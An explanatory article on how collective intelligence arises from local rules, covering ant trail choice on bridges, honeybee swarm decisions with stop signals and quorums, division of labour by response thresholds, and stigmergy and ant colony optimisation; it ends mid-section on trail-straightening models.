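# How collective intelligence emerges from local rules in multi-agent systems, and what is still unexplained

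## What it means for a group to act without a leader

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve a problem better than its members could alone, judged by a stated measure of performance. Ant colonies choose routes, honeybee swarms choose nest sites and teams of robots search an area, often without any member directing the others or knowing the state of the whole group. The process behind this is usually called self-organisation, in which order arises from interactions among a group's members, without a leader, plan or outside template. Biologists, physicists and roboticists have studied it for decades, and researchers now also study it in groups of AI programs.

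*Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (Goss, Aron and Deneubourg, 1989) describes a simple case, a laboratory experiment in which a bridge with two branches of different length joined a nest to a food source. Most of the traffic came to use the shorter branch, although no ant had to compare the two. Ants lay pheromone, a scented chemical, as they walk, and tend to take the branch that smells stronger. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues explained in a 1997 review of self-organisation in social insects that the first ants to return are those that happened to take the short branch both ways. Their scent makes the ants that set out next more likely to take that branch, and these ants add more scent to it.

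The ants on this bridge illustrate most of the field's vocabulary. Each ant is an *agent*, which is anything that senses part of its surroundings and acts on them. Robots, simulated particles and programs can also be agents. "Prefer the branch that smells stronger" is a *local rule* because an ant can follow it using only what it senses nearby or remembers itself. The pheromone is a *trace*, a lasting change an agent makes to its surroundings that later affects what agents do. Coordination through traces instead of direct messages is called *stigmergy*.

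More scent draws more ants, which leave more scent. This is *positive feedback*, in which a change makes more of the same change likely. *Negative feedback*, in which a change sets off something that opposes it, stops the traffic from growing for ever, because the colony has only so many foragers, ants eat their fill, and food runs out. *Noise*, the random part of an agent's sensing or action, also matters, because when the branches are equally long, a few chance choices early on can tip the colony towards one of them. *Emergence* is the appearance at group level of a property that no member has and no rule specifies. The colony's preference for the shorter branch is an example, since the ants' rule does not involve length.

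An observer can measure how far the colony has settled on one branch by dividing the difference in traffic between the branches by the total traffic. The result is 0 when the ants split evenly and 1 when they all use one branch. Physicists call a number that measures how ordered a group is an *order parameter*. An order parameter can change abruptly. Pheromone evaporates, so a colony with too few ants loses its trail before enough others arrive to renew it. The number of ants at which trails begin to hold is a *threshold*, the value of a condition, such as density or noise, at which the group's behaviour changes in kind. To calculate a threshold, researchers often start with a *mean-field approximation*, which assumes that every agent responds to the average of the whole group. On the bridge, each ant would respond to the average scent on each branch instead of the scent under its own antennae.

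A *language-model agent* is a program that uses a large language model, a system trained on text to produce more text, to choose its actions. When several of these agents edit a shared file, they leave traces for one another, somewhat as ants do. How far the rest of the vocabulary applies to them is an empirical question.

### What counts as self-organisation

Researchers agree more readily on examples of self-organization than on its definition. In *Self-Organization in Relation to Several Similar Concepts*, Anderson (2002) listed ten published definitions and thought a single satisfactory one was unlikely. Much of the difference between them comes from what each author wanted to exclude.

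The physicist Hermann Haken's 1988 definition excludes *specific* interference from outside. Energy and material may flow into the system as long as they do not impose its structure. For instance, the experimenters who supply food and build a bridge with equal branches act on the colony, but they do not choose which branch it uses. Haken's definition does allow a leader, since a group that obeyed one of its own members would need no outside interference.

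Scott Camazine and colleagues published a stricter definition in 2001, the last in Anderson's table. The pattern must come solely from numerous interactions among the components, and the components must follow rules that use only local information, "without reference to the global pattern". This excludes patterns directed by a commander who surveys the whole group, as well as patterns built from a blueprint, because following a blueprint means referring to the global pattern.

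It also excludes templates, which are patterns already present in the surroundings. Many ant species distribute their eggs, larvae and pupae along gradients of temperature and humidity, and the gradient gives the brood its orderly arrangement. Bonabeau and colleagues give two signs that help distinguish templates from self-organisation. Building from a template requires no critical number of individuals, and it does not have several possible stable outcomes. Self-organised groups often have both a critical number and several stable outcomes. The colony with two equal branches, for example, could have settled on either. Real groups can combine the two mechanisms, and Anderson suspected that pure self-organisation is rare in nature.

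Even "local" is hard to define in borderline cases. In Anderson's example, bumblebees fan their wings when the nest gets too warm, each bee starting at her own threshold temperature. A bee senses only the air around her, but the air in the nest is fairly well mixed, so every bee senses nearly the same temperature, which reflects what all the others have been doing. Anderson still counts the decisions as local. In such a nest, the mean-field approximation would be nearly exact.

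Gershenson (2024), in *Self-Organizing Systems*, offers a loose notion of self-organisation rather than a definition: a system can be described as self-organising when its elements interact to produce a global function or behaviour. This excludes central control and work that members divide among themselves without needing to interact. Gershenson treats self-organisation as a way of describing a system, not a property of it, so the question is when the description is useful. The drawback is that whether a system counts as self-organising depends a good deal on the observer. W. Ross Ashby, the cyberneticist who coined the term in 1947, later pointed out that almost any system will organise itself if the state in which it settles is called "organised".

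In 2004 Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger, in *Quantifying Self-Organization with Optimal Predictors*, tried to take the observer's taste out of it. Their measure, statistical complexity, is the least information about a system's past that anyone needs in order to predict its future as well as possible. In symbols,

C = I[ε(ℓ⁻); ℓ⁻]

where ℓ⁻ is everything in the past that could have influenced a given point, ε(ℓ⁻) is the set of all pasts that lead to the same forecast for that point, and I is the information, in bits, that one quantity carries about the other. A system has self-organised between two moments if C has risen and outside agents do not account for the whole rise.

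The three tested this on simulated grids of 300 by 300 cells in four colours, where a cell moves on to the next colour once the number of neighbours with that colour reaches a threshold. From a random start, complexity rose and levelled off whatever the threshold. It ended highest where spiral waves formed and lower where the grid froze into solid blocks, which agrees with how organised the patterns look. The measure is zero for both pure randomness and complete uniformity, whereas an order parameter for agreement would be 1 for complete uniformity, so the two measure different things. The method's inventors had no way to say how much of a rise in complexity comes from structured input. This gap matters for animals because an ant colony in a real landscape receives structured input all the time.

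In the bridge example, "emergent" describes a property that no member has and no rule states. This leaves open whether the property can be predicted from the rules. Anderson uses the word in a stronger sense, describing an emergent pattern as one that nobody could deduce even from full knowledge of the components and their interactions. That definition would rule out ever predicting an emergent structure from the rules, leaving nothing to investigate.

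The members of a leaderless group need not be simple. Seeley (2002) argues in *When Is Self-Organization Used in Biological Systems?* that central control of a large group needs a channel that brings dispersed information to one place, a supervisor able to process it, and a way to send instructions back. No social insect has such a colony-wide network, and the queen lays eggs but gives no orders. Yet a honeybee worker responds to at least 17 signals and 34 other cues inside the hive. A scout may spend 20 to 40 minutes inspecting a tree cavity's volume, entrance and height off the ground before she returns to advertise it. Seeley objects that many studies assume the members are simple because a model with simple members works. Such a model shows that simple members could produce the group's behavior, not that the real members are simple.

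### Order and intelligence

A flock in which every bird flies the same way is highly ordered, but whether it is doing anything intelligent depends on what the birds need. The direction they share may lead away from food. Seeley cites a case that William Beebe described in 1921 from Guyana, where army ants followed one another round a circle about 100 metres across for two days, gradually dying of exhaustion. The circle had no leader and kept its shape well, but it solved no problem that the ants had.

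A claim of collective intelligence needs a task and a baseline. Leonard and Levin (2022), in *Collective intelligence as a public good*, propose measuring it as the difference between what the group achieves and what its members achieve on their own, after accounting for the use of resources such as energy and attention. The definition of performance must also include trade-offs, because a group that ignores unimportant disturbances well may also miss a weak but important signal. For engineers, they also suggest comparing the decentralised group with the same system under central control. Decentralising sometimes reduces performance only slightly. For example, when robots each take noisy measurements of part of a signal and share information with a few neighbours, each can recover the estimate that a central computer would have made, provided that the network connects them all and they exchange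 updates often enough.

A majority vote can be more accurate than the individual voters. Suppose three voters answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right 78.4% of the time, because all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. With eleven such voters, the figure is about 92%. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the first theorem of this kind in 1785, and *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) reviews the theorems that developed from it. The gain depends on the voters' competence as well as their independence. If each of the three is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than a single voter.

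Copying removes the gain. If all three repeat one voter's answer, the group is right 70% of the time, exactly like that voter. In fact a single copier is enough, because two identical votes always form a majority of three and the remaining voter can never change the result. Agreement meanwhile goes up. Three independent voters are unanimous in 37% of cases and three copies of one voter in all of them, so the change that brings order to its maximum takes 8.4 percentage points off accuracy. (Copying can still help where the copied voter knows more than the others.)

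Whether a group counts as collectively intelligent can depend on what it is compared with. If three independent voters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority is right 79.2% of the time, which is above their 70% average but below the best voter's 90%. Casadei (2023), in *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering*, a survey of the computer-science literature, notes that several authors speak of negative collective intelligence when a group does worse than one of its members. This vote fails by that standard, even though it beats the average member. Another definition in the survey, from Tadeusz Szuba in 2001, compares the problems members solve together with those they solve without interacting.

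Unlike the ants, the voters do not interact, and somebody has to count their votes. Their collective intelligence therefore involves no self-organisation, while the army ants' circle was self-organised but useless. The ants on the bridge show both, because their choices add up in the pheromone they leave.

With real animals, it is often hard to establish the baseline, which is how well an individual does alone. Every bird already has a brain, and the links between birds are far less structured than those between neurons, so it is not obvious why a flock should solve problems better than one of its members. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap*, a survey of research on things that move under their own power, makes this point and lists finding puzzles that can measure both the individual and the group among the main challenges.

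### Origins, and what the evidence has to answer

Physicists and chemists did much of the early rigorous work on self-organisation, and animal behaviour researchers took it up later. Pierre-Paul Grassé, a French termite researcher, coined "stigmergy" in 1959 for the way a half-built nest prompts termites to keep building. In 1987 Craig Reynolds published a computer simulation of flocking in which each bird steered in response to its neighbours and nobody scripted the flock's path. Gerardo Beni and Jing Wang introduced the phrase "swarm intelligence" in 1989, in work on robotic systems made of many simple units.

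Reynolds's simulated birds moved convincingly enough to show that steering by one's neighbours can produce something like a flock, but the simulation could not establish that starlings steer this way. There are three questions here, and they need different kinds of evidence.

Which interactions suffice to produce a given structure? A simulation or a mathematical proof can settle this, and so can a group of robots.

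It can be hard to tell which interactions are at work in a real group. *Polistes* paper wasps, for example, add a new cell to the comb with probability 0.55 at a site where three walls already stand, and 0.05 where there are two. They seem to be responding to the shape of the site, but Anderson reports a proposal by István Karsai and Zsolt Pénzes that the age of the neighbouring cells may explain the building better. If both rules lead to similar combs, researchers can't tell from the finished comb which one the wasps follow, and have to watch or manipulate the wasps to find out.

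Shalizi and colleagues held that a theory of self-organisation should predict when and why systems take on different kinds and degrees of organisation. Knowing the rules that individuals follow may not be enough to predict this. For example, army ant species form different patterns as they explore. Bonabeau and colleagues cite simulations and field experiments by Nigel Franks and others showing that these differences could come from how prey is spread over the ground, with little or no difference in how individual ants behave.

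## Positive and negative feedback in group decisions

Positive feedback can lead an ant colony to settle on a single path and keep it there after a better path opens. How well a leaderless group decides therefore depends on both what drives the feedback and what opposes it. Biologists have worked this out in most detail for ants choosing between the branches of a bridge and honeybee swarms choosing a nest site.

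### The two-branch bridge

Besides the bridge with a short and a long branch, Jean-Louis Deneubourg, Simon Goss and their colleagues tested Argentine ants, around 1990, on a bridge with two equally long branches. The ants used both about equally at first, but in the end most of the traffic ran along one of them. The team described this with a formula for the probability that the next ant takes branch A:

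P(A) = (k + A)ⁿ / [(k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ]

A and B are the numbers of ants that have already taken each branch. They stand in for the amount of scent, which is reasonable because Argentine ants mark the trail in both directions. However, *Spatial organisation in the Argentine ant Iridomyrmex humilis Mayr* (Aron and Pasteels, 1989) reports longer and more frequent marks on the way back to the nest. The constant k sets how much traffic a branch needs before its scent has much effect, and n sets how sharply the ants respond to a difference between the branches. For the Argentine ants, k = 20 and n = 2 fit well.

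Suppose 10 ants have taken branch A and 5 have taken branch B. The next ant chooses A with probability 30² / (30² + 25²) = 0.59. If 100 ants have taken A and 50 have taken B, the probability is 120² / (120² + 70²) = 0.75. A has had two thirds of the traffic in both cases, but its share tends to shrink in the first, where the probability is below two thirds, and to grow in the second, where it is above.

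When the split is close to even, the formula multiplies A's excess over one half by nT / (2k + T), where T is the total number of passages so far. The changeover comes when this factor rises above 1, at T = 2k / (n − 1), which is 40 passages for these ants. After that, a small lead grows and the colony ends up on one branch.

If n = 1, the factor stays below 1 however many ants have passed. Early choices still shift the split, but each new ant has less effect as the total grows, so the split settles at a value set by chance. The colony never commits to one branch, even though its ants respond to scent and there is positive feedback. With k = 20, about 95% of such colonies would end with between 35% and 65% of their traffic on branch A.

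When the branches differ in length, the formula shows how strongly the first returning ants favor the shorter one. If ten ants set out along each branch at the same moment, those on the short branch reach the food first. There they find the scent of ten ants on their own branch and none on the other, because no ant has yet arrived by the long branch. Each of them then returns by the short branch with probability 30² / (30² + 20²) = 0.69.

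This mechanism favours the quickest route, which is usually also the shortest in a laboratory but may not be outdoors. *Foraging ants trade off further for faster* describes carpenter ants that used natural bridges to take longer but faster routes.

### What a single ant does at the fork

Deneubourg's team fitted the formula to whole-colony traffic, but several different individual rules could produce the same totals. In *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)* (2012), Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues measured how individual ants respond to pheromone. They let twelve groups of 1,000 workers each explore an empty arena one metre across for an hour, and analysed about 600,000 short stretches of walking. The pheromone is invisible, so they estimated the amount at each spot from the number of ants that had already crossed it.

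The ants turned towards the side with more scent, by an angle proportional to (L − R) / (L + R), where L and R are the amounts just ahead on the left and right. The largest average turn was about 35 degrees. This response follows Weber's law, under which a response depends on the relative difference between two stimuli. It corresponds to n = 1, so a colony of ants that respond this way should never commit to a branch.

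The way out of the contradiction is the walk up to the fork. An ant keeps veering slightly towards the stronger scent while its random errors partly cancel out, so even a mild preference can bring most ants to the same side. Perna and colleagues derived the resulting probability of going left, which has the form

P(left) = ½ [1 + erf(c (L − R) / (L + R))]

The error function, erf, is an S-shaped curve that tracks the accumulated area under a bell curve. The constant c rises with the length of the approach and falls with the noise in the ant's steps. When the left side holds two thirds of the scent, c = 2 gives a probability of 0.83, so the lead grows. With noisier steps and c = 0.5, the probability is 0.59 and the lead shrinks.

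Simulated ants with the measured turning rule put about 70% of their traffic on one branch of a simulated bridge, so the rule is compatible with the colonies' behaviour. In a simulated open arena, however, their trails were more winding and had more loops than those of real ants. Perna and colleagues concluded that the response to a single pheromone cannot fully explain the trails' structure.

### When the better branch opens late

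Goss and colleagues also gave colonies only a long branch at first, then opened a branch half as long 30 minutes later. In most trials, the majority of ants stayed on the long branch. Experiments with the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, had similar results.

Deneubourg's formula accounts for this. After 500 passages on the long branch and none on the short one, the next ant takes the short branch with probability 20² / (20² + 520²), or about one chance in 680. Nearly all the ants therefore take the long branch and add more scent to it. The colony's early decision was correct because the long branch was then the only one, but the ants can revisit that decision only through rare individual errors.

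Evaporation does not solve the problem, partly because it is slow. In laboratory tests cited by Perna and colleagues, a synthetic version of the Argentine ants' trail compound had a half-life of around 30 minutes, and extracts from the ants' own bodies had a half-life of around four hours. Evaporation also removes the same fraction of scent from both branches, so it does not change their ratio, and ants on the busy branch replace the scent that branch loses.

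A trail fades only if traffic is too light to keep its scent above the level at which ants respond, and even very light traffic can be enough. *Optimal Traffic Organisation in Ants under Crowded Conditions* (Dussutour, Fourcassié and colleagues, 2004) models *Lasius niger* trails whose scent lasts 40 minutes on average and starts to affect ants at about the amount six ants deposit. Without crowding, the balance between marking and decay lets a colony settle on one branch once more than 0.15 ants set out per minute, or about one every seven minutes.

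Crowding is a stronger check. Dussutour and colleagues gave five colonies of 500 workers a bridge with two equal branches, each 10, 6, 3 or 1.5 millimetres wide, and ran twelve one-hour trials at every width. On the widest bridge, most ants used the same branch. In most trials on the narrower bridges, neither branch carried more than two thirds of the traffic. The number of ants crossing per minute was the same at every width, because the second branch made up for the lack of room on the first.

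When an ant that had just entered a narrow branch met another head-on, the oncoming ant pushed her onto the other branch with probability 0.57, and the scent she laid there attracted others. Ants almost never pushed each other aside on the 10-millimetre bridge. According to the equations with these measurements included, traffic evens out between the branches once about 9 ants a minute set out over a 1.5-millimetre bridge, or about 58 over a 10-millimetre bridge. In both cases, this happens before the branches reach capacity.

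In simulations where ants turned back after a collision instead of changing branch, the traffic stayed on one branch and the total flow was lower. Nobody stopped real ants from pushing, so the evidence that pushing causes traffic to spread to the other branch comes only from the observed collisions and how well they fit the model.

A more recent experiment suggests that ants can also create obstructions themselves. In *Argentine ants regulate traffic flow with stopped individuals*, Dobramysl, Garnier and colleagues (2024) tracked ants on bridges of various widths and found that a few stood still for long periods while the others walked round them. A higher proportion of ants stood still on wider bridges, where they confined the moving traffic to a narrower strip. If stationary ants do restrict traffic in this way, the width of a bridge is a poor guide to the width the traffic uses, and models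 like Dussutour's would have to include the ants that stop.

### How a honeybee swarm chooses a nest

When choosing a home, honeybees can oppose positive feedback more directly, with a signal that one bee uses to quieten another. When a colony outgrows its hive, the old queen leaves with about half the workers, and this swarm clusters, usually on a tree branch. Several hundred scouts then look for a cavity for a new home.

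Seeley, Visscher and Passino (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms*, recount how Martin Lindauer discovered that scout bees advertise nest sites. He saw bees on the surface of a swarm performing waggle dances, which foragers use to direct nestmates to food, but these dancers carried no nectar or pollen. Other scouts follow a dance, inspect the site and may then dance for it themselves, so the dances recruit more dancers much as scent recruits more trail-laying ants. Scouts dance longer for better sites, which therefore tend to gain support faster.

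In the Live Science article *Head Butts & Waggle Dances*, Seeley said he and his colleagues had thought a honeybee swarm's choice of nest site was "just a race" to attract enough bees. But they already knew that foragers sometimes butt their heads against a dancer while vibrating briefly. Biologists call this the stop signal. One stop signal rarely ends a dance, but several together often do.

Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, looked for the signal among scouts. In close-up recordings of 40 dancers on two swarms, 23 dancers received a total of 109 stop signals and stopped dancing an average of 36 seconds after their first. On three more swarms, the team recorded 525 signals during 109 dances, concentrated near the ends of the dances. This held even for long dances, which counts against the idea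 that signals and endings both simply become more likely as a dance goes on. The team did not deliver any signals to the dancers, so the evidence that signals end dances comes from this timing.

For the main experiment, the researchers took two swarms, one at a time, to an island with no natural nest cavities and set out two identical nest boxes. They marked scouts pink at one box and yellow at the other. While a swarm was choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and only 24 from scouts of their own, a far larger imbalance than the numbers of marked scouts could explain. Once a swarm had chosen, the pattern disappeared, and dancers received 185 signals from the other colour and 210 from their own.

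Two further swarms had only one box. During the decision, 26% of their 38 dancers received stop signals, compared with 66% of 74 dancers when there were two boxes. Four swarms is a small sample, but the differences are large and both comparisons suggest signalling between rival camps. How a scout recognises a rival is unclear. She may read the location from the dance or smell where the dancer has been. The paint is an unlikely cue, since unmarked bees in the earlier recordings also received stop signals.

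### Why stop signals break a tie

*Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* gives equations for a swarm choosing among any number of sites. For two sites, with x_A and x_B as the fractions of scouts committed to each and u as the uncommitted fraction, they become:

dx_A/dt = γ_A u − α_A x_A + ρ_A u x_A − β x_A x_B

dx_B/dt = γ_B u − α_B x_B + ρ_B u x_B − β x_A x_B

u = 1 − x_A − x_B

The terms in each of the first two lines represent, in order, uncommitted scouts finding the site on their own (at rate γ), committed scouts losing interest (α), scouts being recruited by dancing (ρ), and scouts giving up their commitment after stop signals from scouts committed to the other site (β).

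If the sites are equally good, their rates are equal. Subtracting the second equation from the first then shows how A's lead, d = x_A − x_B, changes:

dd/dt = (ρu − α) d

The larger camp's lead grows when each committed scout recruits others at a higher rate (ρu) than it loses interest (α). The stop-signal rate β does not appear in this condition because the signals remove equal numbers of scouts from both camps. The signals still determine the outcome, because they return scouts to the uncommitted pool and so raise u. The larger camp has more dancers to recruit these scouts and has lost a smaller fraction of its members.

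In *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013) set γ and ρ equal to a site's value v, and α equal to 1/v. Take two sites of value 2. Without stop signals, the swarm settles into a tie with 8% of scouts uncommitted. There, ρu is about 0.16, well below α = 0.5, so any lead shrinks. With stop signals at β = 8, a tie leaves 37% uncommitted and ρu is about 0.73. Even a slight lead then grows, and the swarm ends with 65% of scouts committed to one of the sites, determined by chance, 10% to the other and 25% to neither.

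A tie between two sites of equal value v breaks only if the strength of inhibition, β, is greater than 4v³ / (v² − 1)², for v above 1. This threshold is about 3.6 when both sites have value 2 and about 1.7 when both have value 3, so breaking a tie between better sites takes less inhibition.

The outcome also depends on which dancers the scouts inhibit. Seeley and colleagues analysed a version in which scouts send stop signals to every dancer they meet. Each dancer is then equally likely to be stopped whichever site she supports, so the smaller camp loses no greater share of its dancers, and a swarm with two equal sites stays tied. The swarm also stays tied if scouts convert their rivals directly, without an uncommitted stage, provided that commitment fades even slightly over time.

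A tie can be useful when both sites are poor. Pais and colleagues simulated a swarm that stayed undecided between two poor sites until scouts found a better third one, which it then chose. They suggest that a swarm running short of honey could force a decision by gradually increasing its stop signalling. Real swarms have picked a good site from among four mediocre ones, which fits the model but does not show that they adjust their signalling in this way. *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* reports that bees' response to stop signals depends on colony size, so using a single fixed β for the strength of inhibition is a simplification.

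The kind of inhibition that suits nest choice may not suit other tasks. *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments* compares four kinds of inhibition in a model of bees foraging at two feeders that change in quality. Direct conversion of rivals worked best. Foragers have to keep switching as the feeders change, whereas a swarm moves to a new nest once and must do so together.

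### How the scouts know when to stop

About an hour before a swarm of bees flies off, scouts begin to make a high-pitched piping sound, which prompts the other bees to warm their flight muscles to around 35°C. In *Choosing a home*, Seeley and Visscher (2003) asked whether the scouts start piping when they reach a consensus, with all the dancers advertising the same site, or a quorum, with enough bees at one site.

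Seeley and Visscher watched four swarms choose between two nest boxes, each 250 metres from the swarm, while observers counted the scouts at the boxes every five minutes. Piping consistently began after 10 to 15 or more bees had gathered at one box. It did not require consensus among the dancers, since in one swarm it began twice on the same day while the dancing was almost evenly divided between the boxes. Consensus was not sufficient either, because the same swarm stopped piping when storm clouds arrived, although plenty of scouts were still at the favoured box and the dancers still agreed.

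These observations are correlational, and the two researchers concluded only that the quorum hypothesis may be true. A stronger test would change the number of bees at a box without changing the dancing.

A quorum is a local cue because a scout can detect it at the site without surveying all the dancers on the swarm. However, preparations can begin while some scouts still favour another site, which is dangerous if the swarm takes off divided. After the decision, scouts begin directing stop signals at dancers for both sites, which quietens the dancing and helps keep the scouts on the cluster, ready to leave with it.

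### Response thresholds and the division of labour

On the bridge and in the swarm, feedback leads most of the group to the same choice. But a colony with several jobs needs its members to make different choices, which negative feedback can bring about if the members differ in sensitivity.

An individual's response threshold is the strength of a stimulus, such as heat or the smell of hungry larvae, at which she becomes likely to start the corresponding task. In 1998 Eric Bonabeau, Guy Theraulaz and Deneubourg analysed a model in which an idle worker with threshold θ starts work, in a short interval, with probability

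P = s² / (s² + θ²)

where s is the strength of the stimulus. Take two workers with thresholds of 2 and 8. At s = 4, the first starts with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. The first worker does most of the work, which reduces the stimulus and makes the second even less likely to begin. This is the negative feedback that divides the labour, and nobody has to assign the jobs.

If the first worker disappears, the stimulus builds up. At s = 16, the second worker starts the task with probability 0.8, as likely to work as the first was before. The model predicts that workers who normally avoid a task will take it up when the specialists are missing. Edward O. Wilson had found this in *Pheidole* ants in the 1980s. When he reduced the proportion of small workers in a colony, the large-headed ones began to do much more of the small workers' jobs. His result fits the model, but it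 could also occur if large workers respond to meeting fewer small ones.

Anja Weidenmüller reported in 2004 that individual bumblebees fan their wings at different temperatures and that fanning strengthens a bee's tendency to fan. This positive feedback could turn small initial differences between workers into specialisation, just as a small early lead on a bridge grows into a trail.

### Speed and accuracy

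A group that decides by accumulating support must set how much support is enough, and requiring more takes longer. Suppose each scout's report favours the better of two sites with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and the group chooses a site once that site leads by a fixed number of reports. With a required lead of one, the group decides after one report and is right 60% of the time. With a lead of five, it is right 88% of the time and needs an average of 19 reports. With a lead of ten, it is right 98% of the time and needs an average of 48.

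This is a step-by-step version of the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe how people choose between two options. Under the model's assumptions, no other procedure reaches the same accuracy in less time on average. A higher quorum similarly makes decisions more accurate but slower, and Seeley and Visscher suggest that bees rely on a quorum because waiting for every dancer to agree would take too long. Pais and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their equations, although the simulated swarms fell short of the optimum.

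However, accuracy may be the wrong goal for a swarm. *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs* points out that the standard drift-diffusion model uses only the difference in value between two options. Decisions in the model therefore take longest when the options are nearly equal, which is when a mistake matters least. With suitable stop signalling, a swarm in Pais's model chooses quickly and at random between two good sites of equal value, but waits for a better one when both are poor.

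## Coordination through traces left in the environment

Honeybee scouts influence one another by meeting on the surface of the swarm, but ants on a trail do not have to meet, because the scent stays on the ground after the ant that laid it has gone. Coordination through such traces is called stigmergy, and the trace can be a half-built nest as well as a scent trail.

### The parts and kinds of stigmergy

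Heylighen (2016), in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism II*, calls whatever carries the trace the *medium*, which can be soil, air, a sheet of nest paper or a shared website. Paredes García (2026), in *Axiomatic Shared-Medium Coordination for Stigmergic Systems*, puts the cycle of traces and responses into symbols. The medium is in some state m, of which an agent observes a part, O(m). The agent's response rule R turns this observation into an action, a = R(O(m)), or into no action. The medium's next state is then

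m_next = F(U(m, a))

where U is the change the agent makes and F is any fading that happens by itself. If nothing fades, a trace lasts until some agent alters it.

An agent responds only to what it observes in the medium, so the trace can come from any agent, including itself. *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (Theraulaz and Bonabeau, 1999) describes a 1978 experiment on a solitary mud wasp, *Paralastor*, which builds a curved funnel over its nest entrance in five stages. Each finished stage is the cue for the next. When the experimenter made a round hole in the neck of a funnel after the third stage, the wasp built a second funnel over the hole. The hole resembled the nest entrance, which normally prompts the wasp to start building. Theraulaz and Bonabeau point out that a second wasp with the same responses could continue the first one's nest, so cooperative building may have needed little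 new behaviour to evolve.

Biologists divide traces into markers, which agents leave as signals, and *sematectonic* traces, in which the work itself is the cue. They also distinguish graded (quantitative) stigmergy, in which more of a trace makes a response more likely, from all-or-none (qualitative) stigmergy, in which different traces trigger different actions. As *Social Cognition, Artefacts, and Stigmergy Revisited* (2016) notes, the two distinctions give four combinations. An ant's scent trail is a graded marker, and a heap of soil that attracts more soil as it grows is a graded sematectonic trace. The wasp's funnel is an all-or-none sematectonic trace. A "taken" label on a job would be an all-or-none marker, since one label is enough.

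Heylighen treats these distinctions as matters of degree, and paper wasps show why. The number of walls at a site on a *Polistes* comb is an all-or-none cue, but it changes only the probability that a wasp will build there. Theraulaz and Bonabeau simulated wasps that added a cell at every two-wall or three-wall site they found, and the comb grew lobes and indentations. When the simulated wasps used the probabilities measured in real colonies, which strongly favour three-wall sites, the comb was round, like a natural one.

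The same simulation method produced much more elaborate nests. Each builder perceived 20 neighbouring cells, each of which could be empty or hold one of two types of brick, so there were about 3.5 billion possible local arrangements. Between 12 and 39 rules, each specifying the brick to place in one arrangement, were enough to build structures that resembled the nests of particular wasp species. Real wasps may use other rules to build these nests.

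### How long a trace should last

For a trace that spreads and fades, such as scent, the standard equation is

∂φ/∂t = D_φ ∇²φ + k₊ρ − k₋φ

The left side is the rate at which the amount of trace, φ, changes at a given place. The first term on the right represents spreading, which moves trace from places with more to places with less at a rate set by D_φ. The second represents deposit, where ρ is the density of agents and k₊ is the amount each one lays per unit of time. The last represents decay, which removes a fixed fraction k₋ per unit of time and gives the trace a half-life of 0.69/k₋.

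The effect of decay depends on how often agents come by. Suppose each ant that passes a spot leaves one unit of scent, and the scent doesn't spread. If ants pass once per half-life, each new arrival eventually finds one unit already there. If they pass ten times per half-life, it finds about 14 units. If they pass only once every five half-lives, it finds 0.03 units, which is probably too little to notice, so the ants no longer coordinate.

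Theraulaz and Bonabeau use the decay of scent trails to explain why colonies that recruit by scent pick the nearest of several food sources. On a long route, the scent can vanish before the next ant arrives. Fast decay therefore helps a colony choose the nearest source, but it also prevents the colony from using a trail to exploit a distant one.

When decay is too slow, agents keep responding to outdated traces. A trail with 14 units of scent takes nearly four half-lives to fall to one unit after the ants abandon it. This takes about two hours if the half-life is 30 minutes and almost four days if it is one day. Slow decay also gives the trace more time to spread. Across a steady, straight trail, the scent falls by a factor of 2.7 over each distance of √(D_φ/k₋), so a trace that lasts four times as long makes a trail twice as wide. The best rate of decay therefore depends on how often agents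 pass and how quickly their surroundings change.

Marco Dorigo and colleagues turned trail-laying into a search method, *ant colony optimisation*, in the early 1990s. A common test is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. A simulated ant chooses its next city with a probability that rises with the trace on the link and falls with the link's length, much as real ants choose a branch. After all the ants have finished their tours, the program updates the trace τ on every link:

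τ_new = (1 − e) τ + Σ 1/L

Here e is the fraction that evaporates, and the sum runs over the ants that used the link, each with a tour of length L. An ant with a tour of length 50 adds 0.02 to each of its links, and one with a tour of length 100 adds 0.01. Links in short tours gain trace and attract more ants in the next round. If e is too high, the trace on good links is lost, and if it is too low, the ants settle early on a mediocre tour. Heylighen notes in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* that such algorithms also route data through communication networks.

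Unlike the ants on Deneubourg's bridge, each simulated ant adjusts how much pheromone it deposits according to the length of its whole tour, so it has to remember the tour.

### Trails that straighten and bend

Ants on open ground have to shape their own route, without the ready-made paths that bridges and city maps offer. In *Stigmergic optimal transport*, Krishnan and Mahadevan (2026) worked out how a group could turn a poor trail into the fastest path between two points. Their simulated agents follow an existing trail and correct it. The ground has a *slowness* ν, the time an agent takes to cover a unit of distance, and each agent's heading varies randomly with strength D_θ.

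To follow the trail, an agent turns towards stronger scent at a rate of

β |∇ log φ| sin(ψ)

where ψ is the angle between its heading and the direction in which scent increases fastest, and β is the following strength. The logarithm means that only relative differences in scent matter, as in the turning response that Perna and colleagues measured in Argentine ants.

The correction is a second turn, of size −Γ/γ. Γ is how much the cost of the trip would rise if the agent's heading at that point rotated slightly, and γ is a penalty on steering, so the agent turns in whichever direction saves time. Agents travel to the target along the current trail, then lay scent and make corrections on the way back. The trail changes little during one trip, so each agent can treat it as fixed, but the corrections add up over many cycles.

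On uniform ground, an initially curved trail straightened. Where two kinds of ground met, the trail bent at the boundary, following Snell's law for light passing from one material into another:

ν₁ sin θ₁ = ν₂ sin θ₂

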